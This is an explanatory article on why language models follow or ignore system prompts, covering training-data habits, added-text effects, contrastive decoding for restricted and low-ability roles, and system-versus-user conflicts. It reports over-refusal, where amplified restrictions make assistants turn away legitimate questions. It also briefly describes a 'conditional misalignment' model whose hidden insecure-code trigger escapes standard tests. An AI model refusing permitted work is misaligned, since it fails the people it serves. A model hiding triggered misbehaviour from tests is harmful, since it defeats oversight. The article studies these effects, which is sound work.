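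The count of 831 shows that questions answered with code were often formal. But a model would learn to answer formal questions with code only if most formal questions were answered that way. The figure for "elucidate" is better evidence of this, at least for that one word. Murray and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the formal coding questions, so the cause of this habit remains a well-supported guess.

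Researchers retrained models to test two other habits. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that follows 93 per cent of such problems in its training data. Models trained on the same problems with the phrase deleted never used it. When the training data mixed the two versions, models used the phrase more often as the share of examples containing it increased.

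The other habit is closer to Haiku's. One Tülu 3 dataset has about 11,000 examples that teach the model to challenge a user's premise, and about 250 of them reject false claims about inventions, such as James Watt inventing the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Either removing the rejections from the training data or adding examples that accept true claims reduced this habit. The retrained models still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims, so they largely kept the behaviour the dataset was meant to teach.

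Later training does not reliably remove these habits. Murray and colleagues followed several of Tülu 3's habits through the remaining stages of its post-training, including reinforcement learning. They found that some grew stronger and others weaker, but most persisted. The habits appeared in all three versions of the model, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion weights.

A developer's template can also trigger a habit. Tülu 3's training data includes tasks that ask the model to extract facts from a passage. These tasks use phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", and their answers are very short. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into this format without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 per cent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent, because it often skipped the working. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, barely changed.

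### What Anthropic's system prompts changed

Most of these tests of Claude used the API, which leaves out Anthropic's system prompts. Murray and colleagues therefore ran SURF again with the published prompts in place and repeated the rewording test. Failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce but did not disappear. Because SURF ran a new search, the improvement can't be just the result of the prompts happening to fix the questions found earlier.

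Anthropic's rules may have countered the habits directly, since the prompts describe in detail how Claude should behave, and those descriptions may help a model pick the right response. But the prompts are also long, and Murray and colleagues suggest that any added text could weaken such a habit by making the input less like the training examples. If a model learned to reject claims about inventions from short, isolated questions, the habit may not carry over to a question that follows several pages of other text.

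In tests, placing up to ten sample exchanges before each question made Tülu 3 much less likely to reject true inventions. This happened whether the examples showed the model accepting true claims, rejecting claims, or answering unrelated questions. Examples of the correct behaviour generally helped more, but ten examples of the bad habit led to a lower rejection rate than one correct example.

This is good evidence that added text can suppress a habit whatever its content, but it doesn't settle how Anthropic's prompts work. The experiment tested a different model and only one habit, and the added text was a series of exchanges rather than a page of rules. Even the content of unrelated exchanges may be somewhat relevant, because they show an assistant answering questions without contradicting anyone. Anthropic's prompts could work both through their content and simply by adding text.

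A study of a different habit supports the idea that distance from the training pattern matters. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models maths and science problems either alone or with irrelevant material, such as passages from Shakespeare's plays. The models' hidden reasoning was up to 74 per cent shorter when the irrelevant material was included, mainly because they did less checking once they had a candidate answer. On one set of olympiad problems, the average length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and the OpenAI model's accuracy fell from 73.8 to 64.0 per cent.

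Rodionov and colleagues then tried two remedies. A prompt demanding maximum effort lengthened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by about 14 per cent with or without the Shakespeare, so the irrelevant text still cut it by half. Fine-tuning a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples that often began with irrelevant text worked better. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text shortened the model's reasoning by 29 per cent, and afterwards by only 2 per cent. One would expect this result if the model had learned to associate checking with problems that appear alone. Accuracy still fell somewhat when the text was present, so unfamiliarity with such text did not explain the whole problem.

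Developers want models to keep the habit of checking their answers. If added text can weaken a model's bad habits, it can weaken good ones too, and a long system prompt might do both. Rodionov and colleagues put the added text in the user's message, so we don't yet know how far a system prompt has the same effect.

Added text can improve a model's answers to some questions and worsen its answers to others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed meaningless strings of letters before exam questions. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on one benchmark fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but on the worst-affected tenth of the questions it fell by 26.2 points, after a correction for chance. Gains on other questions offset most of these losses in the average. The affected questions differed between models, and even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. In the open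 models for which the researchers could compare training stages, post-training made this instability worse.

### Separating the rule from the added text

A test without the production prompt can make a product look worse than it is. Someone who tests Haiku on sums through the API, for example, may see a failure that is rare on Anthropic's website. But Anthropic leaves out the system prompt when it evaluates how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, to get a clearer view of the underlying model. Testing this way also helps a company learn what would happen if a developer didn't include the prompt, though it needs the full prompt to learn how its own product behaves.

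A test can also miss a habit that appears in production, because the production prompt may contain the cue that triggers it. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper, describes a model whose training data was 10 per cent insecure code. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on standard tests, but showed some when the input resembled the coding data. A tester who doesn't know what was in the training data is unlikely to guess such a cue.

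A developer can test whether a rule works because of its content by comparing it with a placebo, irrelevant text of the same length in the same position. Suppose, with invented figures, that a habit appears in 90 per cent of answers with no prompt, 50 per cent with a placebo and 14 per cent with the rule. In log-odds these rates are 2.2, 0 and −1.8. The rule lowered the log-odds by 4.0, but 2.2 of that came from having more text and 1.8 from what the rule said. The rule might therefore have much less effect than expected in a prompt that is already long.

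Studies that include a placebo have found both large and small effects. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of options, such as a memorable round figure and an exact one. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, a model matched its own earlier choices at 0.979. The match fell to 0.918 when the system prompt was a description the model had written of itself. Unrelated prose about ocean currents, of about the same length, moved its choices only modestly less. Without this placebo, a tester would have credited the description with the whole shift, most of which unrelated text could also produce.

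*FinPersona-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark of simulated financial agents, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 its instructions once at the start, then at every step added either the same instructions or legal boilerplate of equal length. The boilerplate barely changed the model's behaviour, while repeating the instructions had about ten times as large an effect. Because the agents already had their instructions in every condition, this test measures the effect of repeating the instructions, not of giving them in the first place.

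Examples can also work better than instructions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, another 2026 paper, tested two ways to stop models from carrying a fine-tuned behaviour into settings where it was wrong. An instruction to distinguish carefully between contexts reduced the problem by at most 6 percentage points in one task and sometimes made it worse in others. Examples of correct behaviour in the relevant setting nearly eliminated it, with one exception. That experiment had no placebo, so some of the benefit may have come simply from adding text.

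The choice of test questions can also make a prompt look more effective than it is. If a habit appears in 100 of 1,000 answers, and a new prompt stops it in 60 of them but causes it in 60 others, the total is unchanged. But a developer who retests only the 100 questions that failed before will see 60 per cent fewer failures and conclude that the prompt works. To catch the new failures, the test set also has to include questions that the model already answered well.

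Shortening a prompt carries a similar risk. If the prompt's length was helping to suppress a habit, deleting a few pages could bring the habit back even if none of the deleted rules mentioned it.

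## Roles that require a model to be less helpful

Some products need a prompt to make the model less helpful than it could be. Companies train helpfulness into models on purpose, whereas the goblins and the false contradictions were accidents. An assistant on a clinic's website may have to turn away questions about physics. A simulated pupil for trainee teachers has to get some sums wrong, and a character aged six shouldn't know the melting point of iron.

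Dong and colleagues tested such roles on five open models and found that an ordinary system prompt often failed. They then strengthened the prompts with contrastive decoding, which changes the logits while the model writes. Their results help explain why the prompts had failed, but also show that making a model obey a restriction more strictly tends to make it refuse legitimate requests too.

### Three roles under an ordinary prompt

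The restricted assistants come from *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with system prompts for 21 assistants that have narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do, gives a stock reply for anything else, and includes examples of good answers and refusals. The benchmark measures how many legitimate questions the assistant accepts and how many off-topic ones it refuses. Some off-topic questions are plain exam questions. Others are disguised exam questions, which a language model has rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job without changing the answer.

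Dong and colleagues tested models on a sample of 2,100 questions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99 per cent of the legitimate ones but refused only 18 per cent of the plain off-topic questions and 1 per cent of the disguised ones. This is the same small model that wrote an email to Apple when its prompt allowed only sales emails. Qwen2.5-7B refused 66 per cent of the plain off-topic questions, but it also refused nearly half of the legitimate ones.

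The simulated student comes from Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*. They had models solve school word problems as a student who was either strong or weak at maths. A one-sentence description of the student had no effect in early trials, so they wrote a detailed one. Their weak student miscalculates, misreads questions, counts on fingers and gives up easily, and they told the model to make realistic mistakes that fit these difficulties. When Dong and colleagues ran this test, Qwen2.5-14B scored 91 per cent as the weak student and 92.5 per cent as the strong one. But Olmo 3.1 32B scored only 19 per cent as the weak student, so an ordinary prompt can be enough to make some models perform badly.

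To test the child role, Dong and colleagues asked models to write essays as people of different ages and scored the essays with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level. This formula uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the school grade needed to read a text. The target for a six-year-old was grade 2, but Qwen2.5-14B wrote at grade 8.2.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding builds on the subtraction described in the opening section. The software runs the model with two prompts, the target prompt, such as the description of the weak student, and a default prompt. For each token of the answer, it subtracts the default logits from the target logits, multiplies the difference by a number α, and adds the result to the target logits. It then picks a token from the new logits and appends it to the answer in both runs.

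In symbols, the new logits are

z_new = z_target + α(z_target − z_default)

When α is 0, the model behaves as it normally would with the target prompt. When α is 1, the prompt's effect counts twice, and when α is 2 it counts three times.

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, one that starts a list and one that starts prose, and the target prompt discourages lists.

| Setting | Logit for "list" | Logit for "prose" | Probability of "list" |
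|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Target prompt, α = 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Target prompt, α = 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| Target prompt, α = 2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.08 |

The target prompt lowers the logit for "list" by 1.0 and raises the logit for "prose" by 0.5, so it lowers the log-odds of a list by 1.5, but a list is still more likely. Each unit of α lowers the log-odds by another 1.5, and the first unit makes prose more likely.

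Putting the new logits through the softmax gives an equivalent formula in terms of probabilities:

p_new ∝ p_target × (p_target / p_default)^α

This version shows why a large α is risky. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a thousand under the target prompt and one in a hundred thousand under the default. The ratio is 100, so α = 2 multiplies the token's weight by 10,000. A token that was a poor choice under both prompts can then become more likely than all the sensible ones.

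The method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary generation. It also needs the model's full logits, so Dong and colleagues tested only open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. A later method, *SyRuP* (2026), combines a similar contrast with a learned reward for following the system prompt.

### Weaker students and simpler essays

Contrastive decoding had its largest effect on the simulated students. The table gives the percentage of maths problems that each model solved.

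| Model | Weak student, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Strong student, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

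The strong student serves as a control, because a method that only damaged the model would lower both scores equally. At α = 2, Qwen2.5-14B lost 80 points as the weak student and 17 as the strong one, so most of the drop came from the role and some from general damage. At α = 1, it lost about 60 points as the weak student and only 2.5 as the strong one.

A score of 11 per cent is not obviously better than 31.5, because the prompt describes a below-average pupil and a pupil who scores 11 per cent gets nearly everything wrong. A teacher could learn little from such a pupil. Believable arithmetic slips and garbled text also lower the score equally.

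The essays improved less than the headline result suggests. Averaged over all the ages, Qwen2.5-14B's distance from the target fell from 3.4 grades to 1.8, but most of the gain came from older writers. Essays by a 12-year-old middle school student fell from grade 12.9 to 6.9 at α = 2, close to the target of 7. Essays by the six-year-old fell only from grade 8.2 to 6.6, still far above the target of 2. With one of the prompts for an 18-year-old, the essays went from 2.4 grades too hard to 2.9 too easy, because the method strengthens a shift in reading level but has no way to stop it at the target.

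Describing the child in more detail simplified Llama 3.1 8B's essays more than amplification did. The more detailed prompt lowered their grade level from 5.6 to 3.9 without amplification, while the shorter prompt with α = 2 lowered it only to 4.9. Grade level doesn't measure whether the writer knows only what a child would know, so a short sentence giving iron's exact melting point could still count as simple writing.

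Instructions that don't conflict with helpfulness need less amplification. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable requirements such as a minimum length or a ban on commas, α = 1 raised strict accuracy in all five models, by 1 to 8.5 points. At α = 2, four of the five did worse than with no amplification. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1, and raising it only if the model still doesn't follow the prompt.

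Amplification also made the wording of the prompt matter less. With five wordings of the same IFEval instructions, one model's accuracy ranged from 56.8 to 63.8 per cent under ordinary prompting. At α = 1 it ranged from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent, and the wording with the lowest accuracy before now had the highest.

### The cost in legitimate questions

Whenever the restricted assistants refused more off-topic questions, they also refused more legitimate ones. Each cell below gives the percentages at α = 0, 1 and 2.

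| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53, 36, 25 | 66, 76, 86 | 35, 44, 62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89, 84, 75 | 33, 46, 59 | 45, 57, 67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90, 80, 73 | 52, 61, 79 | 18, 37, 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99, 73, 44 | 18, 61, 81 | 1, 15, 30 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80, 66, 61 | 50, 76, 77 | 14, 22, 30 |

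Dong and colleagues write in their main discussion that acceptance of legitimate questions "remains stable or even increases" as α rises. Their results contradict this for all five models, and they later acknowledge that the method often achieves safety by refusing too much.

Amplification also leads the assistant to refuse more legitimate questions, because a prompt full of rules about refusing makes refusal slightly more likely even for these, and α in the formula multiplies that effect too. In an invented example, the log-odds of answering any question are 6 under the default prompt, and the restricted prompt lowers them to 4 for a legitimate question and 2 for an off-topic one. With no amplification, the assistant answers 98 per cent of legitimate questions and 88 per cent of off-topic ones, so the restriction seems to have failed. At α = 1 the figures are 88 and 12 per cent, which may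 be acceptable. At α = 2 the assistant answers almost no off-topic questions but only half of the legitimate ones.

A combined score can hide this. *OffTopicEval* takes the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. Llama scores 49.9 at α = 1 and 49.0 at α = 2, so the two settings look equally good. But the assistant helps 73 per cent of the people it is meant to serve at α = 1 and only 44 per cent at α = 2.

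The right setting depends on what people ask. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 questions to a product are legitimate and the other 50 are plainly off-topic. On Llama's figures, the assistant with no amplification wrongly refuses about 11 questions and wrongly answers 41. At α = 1, it wrongly refuses 261 and wrongly answers 20. The higher setting therefore prevents 21 off-topic answers but wrongly refuses 250 more legitimate questions, which is worthwhile only if an off-topic answer is much more harmful than a refusal.

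Dong and colleagues also tried a different contrast, which caused fewer refusals of legitimate questions. They replaced the default prompt with one describing the fault they wanted to remove, an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. Llama then still accepted 96 per cent of legitimate questions at α = 3, and its refusals of plain off-topic questions rose from 18 to 63 per cent. The claim that acceptance remains stable fits this version of the method much better than the main one.

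However, this version did little against disguised questions. Llama refused only 5 per cent of them at α = 3, and the other four models refused fewer than they had with no amplification. Dong and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that handling such questions is a strength of this version.

The same trade-off can appear when a developer changes only the text. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each question, telling the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. The results differed greatly between models:

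| Model | Legitimate questions accepted, before and after | Disguised questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6, 98.3 | 4.2, 85.4 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1, 98.2 | 63.4, 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7, 56.6 | 37.3, 93.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7, 37.1 | 18.2, 69.3 |

The one-sentence reminder fixed most of the problem for Llama 3.3 70B with almost no downside, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than 40% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

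### Why the prompts had failed

A prompt can fail because the model does not connect it with the required behaviour, or because the connection has too small an effect. Contrastive decoding helps tell these apart. If a prompt had no effect on the logits, the difference between the two runs would be zero, and multiplying it by α would change nothing. Since amplification made Qwen2.5-14B answer like a weak student, the prompt must already have been pushing it towards wrong answers when it scored 91 per cent.

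The prompt's effect was hard to see partly because Dong and colleagues always selected the most probable token, which hides any shift in probabilities that leaves the same token on top. Stronger amplification can reveal such a shift, but it also amplifies any other differences between the two prompts, so revealing a shift doesn't prove that the model had a good idea of how a weak student thinks.

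Other evidence suggests that models can play a less capable role better than they do at first. Senthil Kumar and colleagues asked models to check whether their first answer fitted the role and then revise it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 99 per cent with no role, scored 74 per cent as a weak student on its first attempt and 27 per cent after revision. But showing it an example of a weak student's answer raised its score to 93 per cent.

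OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 99 per cent every time, even after revision. The prompt changed how the student talked but not the final answer. A judge model rated the contrast between the weak and strong students it played as clear, with an average of 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3.

Some failures have causes other than the prompt's weak effect. Amplification can only strengthen changes that the prompt already causes, so it can't supply missing knowledge of how a six-year-old writes. When Qwen2.5-14B played a six-year-old, the first unit of α lowered the grade level of its writing by 1.2 and the second by less than half a grade. Llama refused 30 per cent of disguised questions at α = 2, which suggests that the prompt often did little to move its answers in the right direction, perhaps because the model didn't recognise the disguise.

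Dong and colleagues attribute the models' resistance to training for helpfulness, which is a plausible explanation for refusals. They did not compare their models with versions that had no post-training, so the experiment can't show which stage of training produced it. The tendency to give correct answers to maths problems could also come from the text that models first learn to predict, where worked solutions are usually right.

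### Restricted roles on leading models

The largest commercial models of 2025 were much better at staying within a restricted role than the small open ones. Lei and colleagues gave the commercial models the English questions with an ordinary prompt.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
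| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 99% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100% | 8% | 78% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nearly all off-topic questions without turning away many legitimate ones, so the trade-off is not fixed. It is severe when a model distinguishes the two kinds of question poorly, because any general push towards refusing then affects both. The cheaper models failed in different ways, so a prompt that works on a company's best model may not work on its smaller one.

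Hidden reasoning did not reliably help models refuse off-topic questions. With reasoning, the refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 97 to 38 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but rose from 82 to nearly 100 per cent for the 30-billion version.

A single lapse can also weaken a restriction for the rest of a conversation. Lei and colleagues gave a human-resources assistant a disguised off-topic question that it was known to answer, then asked another off-topic question, either plain or disguised. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6 to 53.0 per cent for plain questions and from 68.9 to 2.8 per cent for disguised ones. The model's earlier off-topic answer was now part of its input and served as an example to follow.

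### Low ability on newer models

Newer models can play many roles well when the role calls for different choices rather than worse performance. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models long descriptions of invented people to play, then set everyday tasks that depended on one trait without naming it. For example, a model playing a vegan had to order a meal without animal products. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1 per cent. In the chat tasks, a conversation partner pressed the persona to act out of character. Claude Opus 5 passed 61.7 per cent of these, while the newer Opus 5.5 passed 79.9 per cent.

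Low ability remains much harder to imitate. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. The prompt described a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who might not always answer correctly. The pupils got 68.7 per cent of the answers right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5 per cent. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox", in which a capable model's reasoning and helpfulness override the description of a less capable person.

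One reason for the gap may be that many customers want an assistant that stays on topic, which gives companies an incentive to train for it, but few want one that fails at reading. The tasks also differ, because a model can refuse in its opening words, but to make a believable mistake it has to depart from a solution it can easily find, at a point where a real pupil would go wrong.

More explicit instructions help some models. Balog and Bakken told two models to answer only 65 to 70 per cent of questions correctly. Llama 3.3 70B largely did not follow this instruction, but the gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score and the real pupils' average fell from 29 points to about 7. Gemini still tended to miss different questions from the pupils. Its success rate on each question correlated with theirs at 0.34, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils.

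Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, tried another explicit rule on three small open reasoning models. They gave the models roles from kindergartener to university teacher and asked them exam questions from elementary school to A-level. With only the role in the prompt, the models correctly answered 81 to 90 per cent of the questions above the role's level. Telling them to reply "idk" to such questions cut this from 84 to 37 per cent for Gemma 4 E4B and from 90 to 43 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, but barely changed it for Olmo 3 7B.

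The rule also brought back the trade-off seen in restricted assistants. Gemma's accuracy on questions the role should be able to answer fell from 91 to 79 per cent, while Qwen's fell by only 1 percentage point. Adding a syllabus of what each role had learned restored most of Gemma's lost accuracy, but it also made advanced answers more common. To control Olmo, Sarapat and colleagues had to write the opening of its response, with a reminder of the role's limits. This cut Olmo's accuracy on questions above the role's level to 25 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on questions within that level from 88 to 51 per cent.

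A prompt that lists the maths skills a simulated pupil has and lacks gives the model a clearer target than "weak at maths". It also lets a tester check separately that the model lost the right skills and kept the others. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) gave models such lists and found that prompting could produce this partial mastery, though how well it worked depended on the model.

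Balog and Bakken had more success by limiting what the model could see. In their method, the model reads the text once and notes at most four facts. Software then removes the text, and the model answers the questions from its notes. The gap between GPT-5.4's score and the pupils' average fell from 29 to 13 points, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's gap fell from 30 to 9. In tests on two other models, keeping four random facts from a longer list worked about as well as keeping the ones the model rated most important, so the gain came mainly from the limit. The method made the scores more realistic, but it didn't make the mistakes much more realistic. GPT-5.4's success rate on each question still had a correlation of only 0.22 with the pupils'.

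## Competing instructions, long lists of rules and long conversations

Most tests of restricted assistants and simulated pupils use one job description and one question at a time. In working products, users ask for things the system prompt rules out, developers add another rule after each complaint, and conversations can run to hundreds of messages. In experiments from 2025, each of these conditions made models follow their prompts less reliably. The models in those experiments are now old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since told developers that newer models often do better with shorter prompts.

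### When the user asks for the opposite

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of simple formatting demands. No single answer can meet both demands in any pair.

| Subject | One demand | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Only English | Only French |
| Letter case | All capitals | All lower case |
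| Length | At least 300 words | Fewer than 50 words |
| Sentences | At least 10 | Fewer than 5 |
| Keywords | Include "awesome" and "need" | Leave them out |
| Frequency | Use "like" at least 5 times | Use "like" fewer than 2 times |

Geng and colleagues put one demand in the system prompt and the opposite demand in the user's message, along with the task. They also tested every pair with the two demands swapped, for a total of 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 tests, and a program checked the answers. In the table below, the first column of figures comes from tests with a single demand. The other two show the percentage of answers that met only the system prompt's demand.

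| Model | No conflict | User asks for the opposite | The same, with "You must always follow this constraint" in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

The conflict doesn't explain all of the drop from the first column to the second. In the tests without a conflict, the single demand was in the user's message, and Mu and colleagues found that models sometimes follow a constraint less well when it is in the system prompt instead. A test with the demand in the system prompt and no opposing request would have separated the two effects.

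It is also debatable whether following the user was always a mistake. A developer who asks for at least ten sentences may only be setting a default that users can change. But "You must always follow this constraint" is hard to read as a default, and even with that sentence in the prompt, GPT-4o was the only model to follow the system prompt in more than half of its answers.

Geng and colleagues also repeated the task in the system prompt, so that both messages asked for a blog post about Japan but specified different lengths. This lowered GPT-4o's score from 47.0 to 31.3 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B's from 14.2 to 4.9, but raised GPT-4o mini's to 54.2. Perhaps the system prompt looked like an earlier version of the request that the user had since revised.

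### How a model's own preference settles the conflict

Each demand was in the system prompt half the time, so a model that ignored placement and always wrote in lower case would score 50 per cent on letter case. GPT-4o's score of 47 per cent therefore does not show that it gave the system prompt much weight.

To find out what each model preferred, Geng and colleagues put both demands in the user's message, where neither had priority, and averaged the results over both orders. They measured the preference as

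bias = (R_A − R_B) / (R_A + R_B)

where R_A and R_B are the shares of answers that met demand A and demand B. A bias of 0.5 means that the model met A three times as often as B, and many of the biases were stronger than that. All six models favoured lower case over capitals, ten or more sentences over fewer than five, and leaving the keywords out over including them. They differed on length. Qwen strongly favoured answers under 50 words, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured answers over 300.

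These preferences are trained defaults, and they can decide a conflict between the system prompt and the user. As an illustration in log-odds, with invented figures, suppose the net push towards the system prompt is the system prompt's push minus the user's. The model's preference for lower case then adds to or subtracts from that difference.

| Preference for lower case | Net push towards the system prompt | Obeys a prompt that wants lower case | Obeys a prompt that wants capitals | Average |
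|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | +1 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 0 | −1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 2% | 45% |

The model in the second row gives more weight to the system prompt and the model in the fourth row gives more weight to the user, yet their averages are only ten points apart. A strong preference pulls both averages towards 50 per cent. A developer who tested the model in the fourth row only with a prompt that asks for lower case could be misled, because it would comply 88 per cent of the time despite giving more weight to the user. To learn whether a model follows the system prompt, the developer has to test an instruction that goes against the model's default.

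Models seldom mentioned the conflict, and mentioning it did not ensure that they resolved it correctly. Llama 3.1 70B pointed out the contradiction in 20.3 per cent of its answers, but it met the user's demand in 37.7 per cent of those answers and the system prompt's in 30.7 per cent. GPT-4o pointed it out in 12.0 per cent of its answers, and of those it met only the user's demand in 0.7 per cent and neither demand in about half. Geng and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's consistency to OpenAI's training in the instruction hierarchy, which teaches models to put a developer's instructions above a user's.

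The models did much better with an explicit ranking. Geng and colleagues labelled the two demands "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and added a sentence saying which to follow if they conflicted. With that sentence in the system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 20.3 to 76.8 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B's from 14.2 to 75.8. The sentence worked about as well or better in the user's message, so the larger models could apply a stated ranking but often failed to infer one from where each demand appeared. Developers can't easily use this remedy because they write the system prompt before they can see and label the user's request. Without the labels, the extra sentence helped most models less, and GPT-4o's score fell to 36.6 per cent.

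### Training on realistic conflicts

Few products have a system prompt with only one instruction. Mu and colleagues built the RealGuardrails benchmark from 14 prompts that people had written for real assistants. It includes 239 handwritten user messages that either fit the prompt or conflict with it without using tricks. About half of these tests add a list of banned words. GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the relevant rules, and agreed with the researchers' verdicts on 94 per cent of a sample of 134 answers.

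They used another 1,850 prompts for training. One describes Carlos the Duck, who lives in Baltimore's harbour and may answer only with quacks and descriptions of what he is doing. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules and wrote roughly five messages that conflicted with them, such as one telling Carlos to speak English, and roughly five that didn't. The messages without a conflict were meant to keep the model from learning to refuse too much, a side effect Dong and colleagues saw when they amplified the prompts of restricted assistants.

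GPT-4o answered all 18,497 messages, and several small models learned from its answers together with other examples. Some of these models then went through direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For a better answer A and a worse answer B, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))])

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and β controls how far the model may move from the starting model. The result gets smaller as A becomes more likely relative to B, so the model learns from an answer that breaks the prompt as well as from one that follows it. In most of the new pairs about system prompts, GPT-4o wrote the better answer, and the worse one was the poorest of three attempts by Mistral 7B, a small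 model that broke system prompts more often.

Training on the realistic examples produced modest gains, and DPO produced large ones on some benchmarks. After both, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini to follow the instruction hierarchy. For RealGuardrails, GPT-4o wrote the example answers and judged the results, which might have favoured the retrained models, but other benchmarks in the comparison used programs to score the answers.

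Mu and colleagues also tried a form of contrastive decoding that compares the model's output with and without the system prompt. It consistently helped the original Llama 3.1 8B but added little or nothing after DPO training, perhaps because the training had already strengthened the same effect.

Narrower training achieved less. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four of their six kinds of conflict, it improved inconsistently on the other two. Learning which language to use when instructions conflict apparently doesn't teach a model a general rule about system prompts. The variety of prompts in Mu and colleagues' data may explain part of the difference, though they also used a different training method and different tests.

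Hidden reasoning helped more on some tests than on others. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o when it had to find the relevant rule among a lot of other text, but it gained less on tests where instructions conflicted. DeepSeek R1, another early reasoning model, did worse than the retrained Llama on every benchmark. R1's published chat template puts the system prompt at the front of the conversation without any marker, and Mu and colleagues thought this suggested that DeepSeek had not prioritized system prompts.

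### Fifty rules at 99 per cent

Even when no instructions conflict, a long prompt gives the model more rules to break. The prompts Mu and colleagues collected contained an average of 5.1 rules that a judge could check objectively. Prompts for large products can contain many more, and the Codex instructions that mention goblins are over 3,500 words long.

Suppose a prompt has 50 rules, the model obeys each of them in 99 per cent of answers, and its lapses are independent. The chance that an answer obeys all 50 is

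0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

so about four answers in ten break at least one rule. The table gives the share of answers that obey every rule for other numbers of rules.

| Obedience to each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules | 50 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

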